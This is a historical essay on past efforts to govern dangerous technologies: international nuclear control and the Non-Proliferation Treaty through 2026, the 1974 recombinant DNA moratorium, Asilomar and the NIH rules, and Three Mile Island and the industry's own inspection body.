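The UN Atomic Energy Commission lasted six years. In January 1952, more than two years after its talks had stopped, the General Assembly dissolved it and passed its work to a general disarmament commission.

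President Eisenhower made the next serious proposal in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly, he described the horror of nuclear war and offered a much smaller plan than Baruch's. Governments would each give some nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. No country would have to disarm first or hand over its mines, so the dispute about who had to go first mattered much less.

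Eisenhower had several motives. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency that resulted, accepts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons. But she thinks he also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks and to turn public attention away from the bomb. Another motive was competition with Moscow. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would side with it.

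The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. It never stored or supplied much nuclear material, because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. But its founding statute allowed it to inspect the projects it helped, and inspection later became its best-known job.

The IAEA came only partly from the alarm of 1945. Bush, Bohr and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had supplied the idea of an international agency, and the debate of 1946 made it familiar to diplomats. But the decision to create one owed more to the hydrogen bomb, the Cold War and hopes for a new industry. Röhrlich considers it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The twelve years between the bombings and the IAEA's creation support that view.

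### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout frightened people because it could harm them in peacetime. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. It dropped radioactive ash on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Over the next few years researchers found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. Scientists and parents' groups demanded an end to testing.

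American, British and Soviet negotiators began formal talks on a test ban in 1958 and disagreed about inspection, as they had in 1946. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government suspected the inspectors would be spies. In the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments gave up on settling the dispute and left underground tests out of the treaty. The Partial Test Ban forbade explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could watch for violations with its own instruments, so it needed no inspectors or agency.

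The treaty is still in force. It has no inspection body, but it works because cheating would be hard to hide. France and China did not sign and went on testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but fallout still dropped sharply, and so did the public's interest. People had mostly been afraid of fallout in their milk, which the treaty reduced. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to test underground and build more weapons, with much less protest than before. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not come into force.

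### A bargain that let five countries keep the bomb

France tested its first bomb in 1960. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb the next year. Washington and Moscow each had a large arsenal by then and neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons, which gave them a common interest they had lacked in 1946. According to Mint's *Middle East conflict*, a committee of eighteen nations negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva between 1965 and 1968. It came into force in March 1970.

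The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, it has a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. These terms differ from the Baruch Plan's on almost every point that had caused trouble.

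| | Baruch's plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | An international authority owns or manages the dangerous ones | Governments and companies keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | Five countries keep theirs and promise to negotiate, with no deadline |
| Inspection | For every member | Compulsory only for members without the bomb |
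| Violations | Certain punishment, with no veto | A report to the Security Council, where the five have a veto |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty put most of the burden on countries without the bomb, whereas Baruch had asked the most of the Soviet Union, the country with the most power to refuse. Many of them accepted because they had no weapons programme to give up, wanted help with nuclear power, or mainly wanted their neighbours to be bound too. India never accepted, and calls the treaty "discriminatory" for letting some countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

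### How safeguards work

The treaty relies on safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each government gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, and every plant records what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors visit to compare the records with the material by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples for analysis. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

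If someone removes enough plutonium for a bomb, about eight kilograms by the IAEA's estimate, the material accounts should no longer balance. But in a plant that handles tonnes of powder or liquid, a slow theft can fall within the measurement error and go unnoticed. Inspectors also cannot seize anything, so they can only hope to discover a diversion early enough for other governments to react. If a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can declare it in breach and report it to the Security Council.

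The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected reliance on inspections alone in 1946, and its worry about hidden factories proved justified in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been secretly enriching uranium with a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. Some of the work had taken place at a site that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but governments can decline to sign it.

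Röhrlich observes that governments chose the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The consultants of 1946 had proposed a better way to deal with cheating, but it was never tried.

### The treaty's record

The treaty has 191 members and was extended indefinitely in 1995. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never signed. The first two have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them but does not confirm it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested several bombs. Counting Israel, nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

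The treaty only partly explains why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. The weapons are expensive, and countries such as Germany and Japan have relied on American protection instead. But the treaty probably made it easier not to build them, because a government that gave up the option could expect inspectors to check its neighbours too.

The five nuclear powers have a weaker record on disarmament, their side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired, and no replacement is in sight. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that, despite many disagreements, the five worked together at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

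Even that draft failed, and the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces occupied. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. These documents don't change anyone's legal duties, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), so the members still have to do what they promised in 1970. They can't agree on what to do next, and their next review conference is not until 2031.

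Iran is a more serious test. IAEA inspectors had found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, most of them from work done over twenty years ago, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States joined in. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them ever since. A second war began in February 2026. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that nobody outside Iran has been able to establish what became of it.

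The board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Baruch had wanted to remove this obstacle. But Wallace had also been right in 1946 that a veto could not stop other countries from going to war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran without the Council's authorisation.

Iran denies any breach, and its officials ask what they gain from a treaty whose members bomb inspected sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* later reported that withdrawal bills were before parliament, and that a senior member had promised parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership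 decided to leave. Iran would then have to give three months' notice, and would become the second country to leave, after North Korea.

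## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed

In July 1974, eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. Governments took more than twenty years after Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The biologists had an easier task than the diplomats because few laboratories could do the experiments yet, no government had to give up a weapon, and the requested halt was for months rather than permanent.

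### What biologists had learned to do

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from more than one source, often from species that cannot interbreed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make it with enzymes from bacteria. One enzyme cuts DNA at every occurrence of a particular short sequence. The cut pieces have matching ends, so a piece from a frog will stick to a piece from a bacterium, and a second enzyme seals the join. Researchers usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. They then put the plasmid into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which makes billions of copies of the foreign gene overnight.

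Part of the problem was the use of *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a harmless microbe might become resistant to antibiotics, start making a toxin, or carry genes from a cancer virus into people. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned microbiologists' safety habits.

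Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to face an objection. He was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus with tumour genes, and Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that the genes could get into *E. coli* and then into laboratory staff. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put his hybrid molecules into bacteria. He held off anyway because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes him discussing the hazards with about eighty people over beer until midnight at a summer school in Sicily in 1971.

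### The letters of 1973 and 1974

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had put a plasmid with an added resistance gene into *E. coli*, where the plasmid copied itself and the gene worked. Participants in that year's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting, heard about the new method and wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to investigate the hazards. A narrow majority also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy's president turned to Berg for advice, and Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974.

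*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually known as the Berg letter, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, including new combinations of resistance to useful drugs. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter asked only for caution in the much larger group of experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and all other experiments could continue.

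The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although the first type of experiment included work much like their own. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

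Many scientists protested, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND comparison of four technologies, reports that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed it, citing an article by Berg. No inspectors checked the laboratories, but researchers would have had trouble hiding a violation for long, since they do experiments in order to publish the results. The moratorium has been a model for later appeals to pause research, including the 2023 call for a pause in training AI systems.

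### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists, plus some lawyers and 16 journalists, while Vermeer gives about 140 participants in all. Five of the scientists came from the Soviet Union. Almost nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories.

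The organisers limited the agenda to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They asked whether the moratorium should end and what precautions should replace it. Three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, had prepared proposals, and participants argued over them for three days. On the third evening lawyers explained that an infected technician could sue, which seems to have made participants more willing to agree. The organisers drafted a statement overnight and put it to the vote on the last morning. Only a handful of people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier.

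The participants could agree on precautions because they did not have to agree on how dangerous the work was. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each level with precautions. Someone who thought a risk was exaggerated could accept the precautions as temporary, because Berg and colleagues expected standards to be strictest at the start and to change with the evidence. A few experiments still had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

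Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, had promoted another helpful idea, which was to weaken the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. If a careless researcher let them escape, bacteria that could not live in the human gut would be much less dangerous. At the time of the meeting, nobody had built a suitable strain.

### The NIH Guidelines

NIH had already set up the committee that the Berg letter asked for, soon called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, so it could use the scientists' draft immediately. NIH (1976) released the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement.

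The Guidelines gave most experiments two ratings. The one for physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding fine sprays of liquid that people could inhale. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure lower than the corridor's, so that air flowed in rather than out. A P4 laboratory had airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, like the laboratories that handled the deadliest known germs.

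The ratings for biological containment, EK1 to EK3, were named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. EK1 was K-12 itself, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 was a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. EK3 was an EK2 strain that researchers had confirmed was safe by feeding it to animals. Biological and physical containment could partly replace each other, so a weaker bacterium could make up for a less secure room.

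NIH made these rules binding through its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its funding, and it had to set up a local biosafety committee to review experiments. The RAC advised, and the local committees did some inspection. But a drug company using its own funds could ignore the rules, because the original Guidelines covered only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

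### Human insulin under the rules

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the scheme worked. Suppose a team wanted to take the insulin gene from human cells and clone it in *E. coli*.

1. **Where the DNA came from.** Human DNA fell into the strictest group, together with that of other primates, because it was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Under the Asilomar statement, the team would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host.
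2. **The combination of ratings.** For random fragments of primate DNA, the Guidelines required either P3 with an EK3 host or P4 with an EK2 host. EK3 hosts were not yet available, which left P4.
3. **Finding a laboratory.** Hardly any university had one. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British government site for research on dangerous germs, to use the P4 laboratory there. After all the showers and changes of clothing, the group found that it had cloned rat insulin, because rat DNA from earlier work had contaminated its materials.

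Genentech, a small Californian company that Boyer had helped to found, made human insulin first, by another route. Its partners built the gene from chemicals, working backwards from the known structure of insulin. The rules were strict about human DNA because a gene taken from human cells might bring something else with it, such as a hidden virus. The artificial gene had never been inside a human cell, so the work could go on under much lighter containment.

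### Cambridge, Britain and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for the evening of 23 June 1976, the day NIH released the Guidelines. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, and the city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. Its members included a nurse who was also a nun, an engineer, and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

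The board heard evidence for months and concluded in January 1977 that the research should go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. The ordinance that the council passed the next month required city inspections and covered everyone doing the research in Cambridge, however they were funded. Cambridge's response was probably the most demanding in the United States, and it came from people outside the field who took the time to learn the subject. The city still issues permits for this research, and many biotechnology companies have moved there despite the rules.

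Britain started its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group at the end of 1976. Its members included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, as well as representatives of employers and the public, so scientists dominated it much less than they had Asilomar. From August 1978, anyone planning genetic manipulation experiments had to notify the group and the government's safety inspectors. Ministers could require this without a new act of Parliament because a general 1974 law on safety at work already covered universities and companies. In 1984 another advisory committee, under the safety inspectorate, took over the group's work.

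The United States had no such law to build on. A committee of federal agencies recommended legislation in March 1977, and members of Congress introduced several bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission with power over all recombinant DNA research, including research by private companies. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation to the federal health department. The sponsors also disagreed about whether cities such as Cambridge could set stricter rules than the federal government's.

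Many biologists at first accepted a federal law, partly to avoid a different ordinance in every university town. They changed their minds during 1977, as the hazards began to look smaller and the proposed laws more severe, and lobbied hard against the bills. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn after Cohen reported evidence that bacteria could join foreign DNA without a scientist's help, although critics thought his experiment rather artificial. The remaining bills failed in 1978.

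This fits the reading of Downs in which institutions created early in a scare outlast it but later proposals do not. The RAC had members, a budget and a rulebook by the time enthusiasm cooled, while Kennedy's commission existed only in a bill. But the evidence had also changed, and Congress might well have dropped the bills for that reason alone.

### Loosening the rules

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely agreed that adding a gene to K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic germ, because it lacked too many of the abilities such a germ needs. NIH then paid for a more direct test. Researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice either escaped infection or caught it far less readily than from the virus itself.

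NIH exempted about a third of experiments from the Guidelines from January 1979, and a year later it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest containment level. At the same time, the government widened the RAC's membership so that about a third of its members represented the public. In 1982 the committee considered making the rules entirely voluntary but rejected the idea. The scientists had promised at Asilomar to adjust the precautions as they learned more, and they did. But nearly all the adjustments loosened the rules, so nobody found out how easily the committee could have tightened them if the evidence had shown greater risks.

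### The committee's second career

With most laboratory work no longer controversial, the RAC took up gene therapy, which treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had already shown the need for some review in 1980, when he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding for the violation.

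The RAC reviewed its first gene therapy protocol in 1989 (Finch and Gostin, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, 2026). It held the review in public, which is unusual for a plan to experiment on patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve each trial, and researchers complained about the duplication. In July 1996, NIH proposed to abolish the RAC (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After objections, NIH kept the committee for public discussion but ended its role in approving trials.

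In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers across the field had failed to report hundreds of serious adverse events. The RAC's reviews mattered again for a while, but the case for them weakened as gene therapy became more routine. From 2016 the committee reviewed only trials with unusual risks, about 1 per cent of the total. In 2019 NIH ended the reviews and replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, to discuss new biotechnologies in general.

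The RAC lasted 45 years, but the panel that replaced it lasted well under ten. NIH told the members in May 2025 that it was closing the panel to improve efficiency, and they met for the last time that September. NIH's director promised that public discussion would continue by "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what these were. Finch and Gostin, who regret the closure, point out that the FDA has no power to weigh questions of values and that local committees have little capacity to do so. Gostin does not defend committees for their own sake, since he also chaired the review that recommended limiting the RAC's role in 2013.

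### The Guidelines and local committees in 2026

Both national committees no longer exist, but the Guidelines still apply to institutions that take NIH money, and each institution still needs a biosafety committee. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a review of the rules for dangerous biological research, gives the minimum as five members, at least two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. Since June 2025 the committees have also had to publish their approved meeting minutes, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

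NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposed a policy for biohazards in general, and NIH took comments until 19 October. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. They would cover natural germs that cause human disease as well as modified ones. This would correct an oddity in the 1976 Guidelines, which covered a dangerous microbe only if someone had altered its DNA.

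NIH (2026) compares the old and new rules and shows that some requirements would loosen and others would tighten. One committee member could approve some low-risk work on behalf of the rest, and genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. The local committees would remain, and enforcement would still depend on NIH funding. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the rules to all its relevant research, but a company that takes none would still not be bound by them, as in 1976.

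### What the scientists left out

Critics have long suspected that the biologists regulated themselves to keep others from doing it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes participants who feared "heavy legislation" and thought writing their own guidelines was the fastest way back to work. The motive was real, but the article goes too far in describing a Congress ready to impose strict rules if the meeting failed, since the main federal bills came two years later. Berg had also held back his own experiments before any politician took an interest. Kennedy's complaint that a group of scientists had made public policy in private is stronger, because the sixteen reporters at Asilomar could describe the decisions but not vote on them.

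The organisers could not claim to be unaware of the ethical questions either. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, shows that the press was already arguing about "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s. In their defence, nobody could do it yet, and four days were barely enough to settle what kind of laboratory each experiment needed. If the participants had also had to decide whether people should ever redesign their children, they would probably have agreed on nothing. But the resulting rules were about containment, and for decades discussion of the ethics depended on an advisory committee that NIH had the power to close and eventually closed.

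Leaving weapons off the Asilomar agenda is harder to excuse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was secretly starting to apply the new genetic methods to weapons. A better agenda might have led more biologists to watch for such work, but it would not have stopped it, since they had no more power over the Soviet government than the atomic scientists had in 1946.

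Containment let scientists continue their research while they were still finding out what the risks were. Without it, they would have had to choose between stopping and taking their chances. The usual defence of the rules also cites the absence of any known epidemic, but that is weak evidence that they worked. If the hazards were as small as the later evidence suggests, there would have been no epidemic without the rules either.

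Later appeals for restraint in genetics have had less success. From 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos meant for pregnancy until there was agreement on safety and ethics. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He went to prison for three years, and Vermeer notes that other researchers had known and had not stopped him. In 1974 most scientists expected to resume work after a specific meeting. The later appeals had no such date, and the disagreement was partly ethical, which more experiments could not resolve.

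### The anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the programme included biological weapons. They also discussed the possible dangers of "mirror" bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

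The American government acted on the idea on 28 July 2026, when it released a policy that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports that a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the work covered. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The penalty is again the loss of public money, so it has little force against a private laboratory that never applies for any.

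## Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own inspectors

The biologists of 1974 wrote rules before any accident had happened, but American nuclear companies acted after one. Within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, they had set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. It still inspects them, and is probably the most admired example of an industry policing itself. It is harder to say how much credit it deserves for safer plants, because the federal regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time.

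### The stuck valve

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stood on an island in the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania's capital. Its water ran in two separate loops. Water in the first loop passed through the reactor under such high pressure that it could not boil, then heated the water in the second loop, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, roughly half full of water with steam above it, kept up the pressure in the first loop.

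Just after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, the likely cause was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some filter valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. The water in the first loop could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to lower the pressure, and eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, which the plant had to remove. Up to this point, the reactor had worked much as designed.

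The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. The company had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and began pushing 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor. But the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, one of the two men at the controls, switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

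So much pressure had escaped through the open valve that, five and a half minutes into the accident, the water around the fuel began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even though the reactor was not full. The operators responded by draining off more water. They had gauges for temperature and pressure, but no instrument showed directly that the two readings together meant the water was boiling.

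Another clue was the temperature of the pipe below the relief valve. It reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures called for closing a backup valve at 130°F. But the relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, the other operator, told the commission.

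Someone closed the backup valve at 6.22 a.m. By then the first loop had lost more than a third of its water, and nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. At one point as much as two thirds of the twelve-foot core stood above the water. Years later, engineers put cameras inside and found that about half of the core had melted.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also saw the level rise and interfered with the emergency water. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they shut the backup valve within about twenty minutes.

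Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that repeating the Davis-Besse operators' mistake at full power could well uncover the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's safety duties, raised the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also identified it. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC published an account of the Davis-Besse incident but listed it as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. One of its inspectors spent five months trying to interest his superiors in the problem, then bypassed them and met two commissioners a week before the accident.

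So the industry already had the information that would have prevented the accident, but it was no one's job to pass it on. This was the gap that the companies' own organisation later filled most convincingly.

### Five days of alarm

Americans were already arguing about nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a dishonest power company, had opened twelve days before the accident, as Walker (2004) points out in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the NRC. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

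Officials then made the fear worse. On Friday 30 March, NRC staff misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many other people left too. Over the weekend, NRC officials feared that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor would explode. They had got the chemistry wrong, and by Sunday experts at national laboratories and other manufacturers had convinced them that the bubble could not contain enough oxygen to explode.

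Very little radiation escaped. One estimate the Kemeny Commission used was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, which means a roughly even chance of no extra deaths. About 325,000 of those people would eventually die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the increase. The commission concluded that the main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The financial harm was much larger, at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the reactor could run again, which it never did. Most of that cost was for replacement electricity.

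### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the commission. The other members included the governor of Arizona, the head of the steelworkers' union, a professor of nuclear engineering, and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown, near the plant. The staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and the commission reported in October 1979.

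Other investigators had blamed the operators. The commission agreed that the operators' mistakes had turned a small fault into a serious accident, but it asked why trained people had made them. Candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations, so choosing stronger candidates would not have solved the problem. The examinations hardly tested whether candidates understood the reactor, and a candidate could fail the section on emergencies and still pass overall. The operators trained on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure.

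The commission criticized the regulator just as harshly. NRC staff had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which automatic equipment has to deal with in seconds, and paid little attention to small leaks, which are more likely and leave time for people to make things worse. They closely scrutinized only equipment classed as "safety-related". Neither the relief valve nor the backup valve behind it qualified, because each was treated as a backup for the other. Companies had come to equate obeying the rules with being safe.

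This finding suggested that more government rules would not be enough. The commission wanted a stronger regulator, but it also thought the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", and suggested that the companies' new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations might do this.

| The commission's recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator | Carter refused, but gave the chairman more power, including command in an emergency |
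| Create a permanent committee to watch over the regulator and the industry | Carter appointed one in 1980, but it closed within about two years |
| Put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of planning outside the plants | Carter did so, and the NRC began to require emergency plans for the ten miles around each plant |
| Make operators attend training schools accredited by the regulator | The industry's institute took on the accrediting, and the NRC accepted its judgement |
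| Collect and study operating experience from every plant | The NRC and the institute each started a programme |
| Have the industry set and police its own standards | The institute did this |

The commissioners came one vote short of recommending a moratorium. Six voted to stop new construction permits until Congress and the president had considered the reports on the accident, four voted against and two abstained. Trunk objected that nobody had shown how a halt without an end date would make any plant safer. The NRC paused licensing anyway and issued no full-power operating licence until August 1980.

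American companies ordered no new reactors for decades after the accident, which might seem a victory for opponents of nuclear power, but the slump had begun earlier. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) attributes much of it to rising costs and weak demand. Forecast growth in peak demand for electricity fell from more than 7 per cent a year in 1974 to about 2 per cent. The report cites an estimate that companies had ordered about twice as many reactors as they needed, and that none of those ordered after 1973 had gone into construction.

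### How the companies inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979. The power companies had agreed to create it before the Kemeny Commission reported, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral, as INPO's first head. He had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. Many of his staff also came from the nuclear navy, which was known for its strict inspections.

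The companies feared each other's mistakes because a bad accident at any one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. A well-run company could not reduce this risk by improving its own plant, so it needed some way to change how badly run companies operated theirs.

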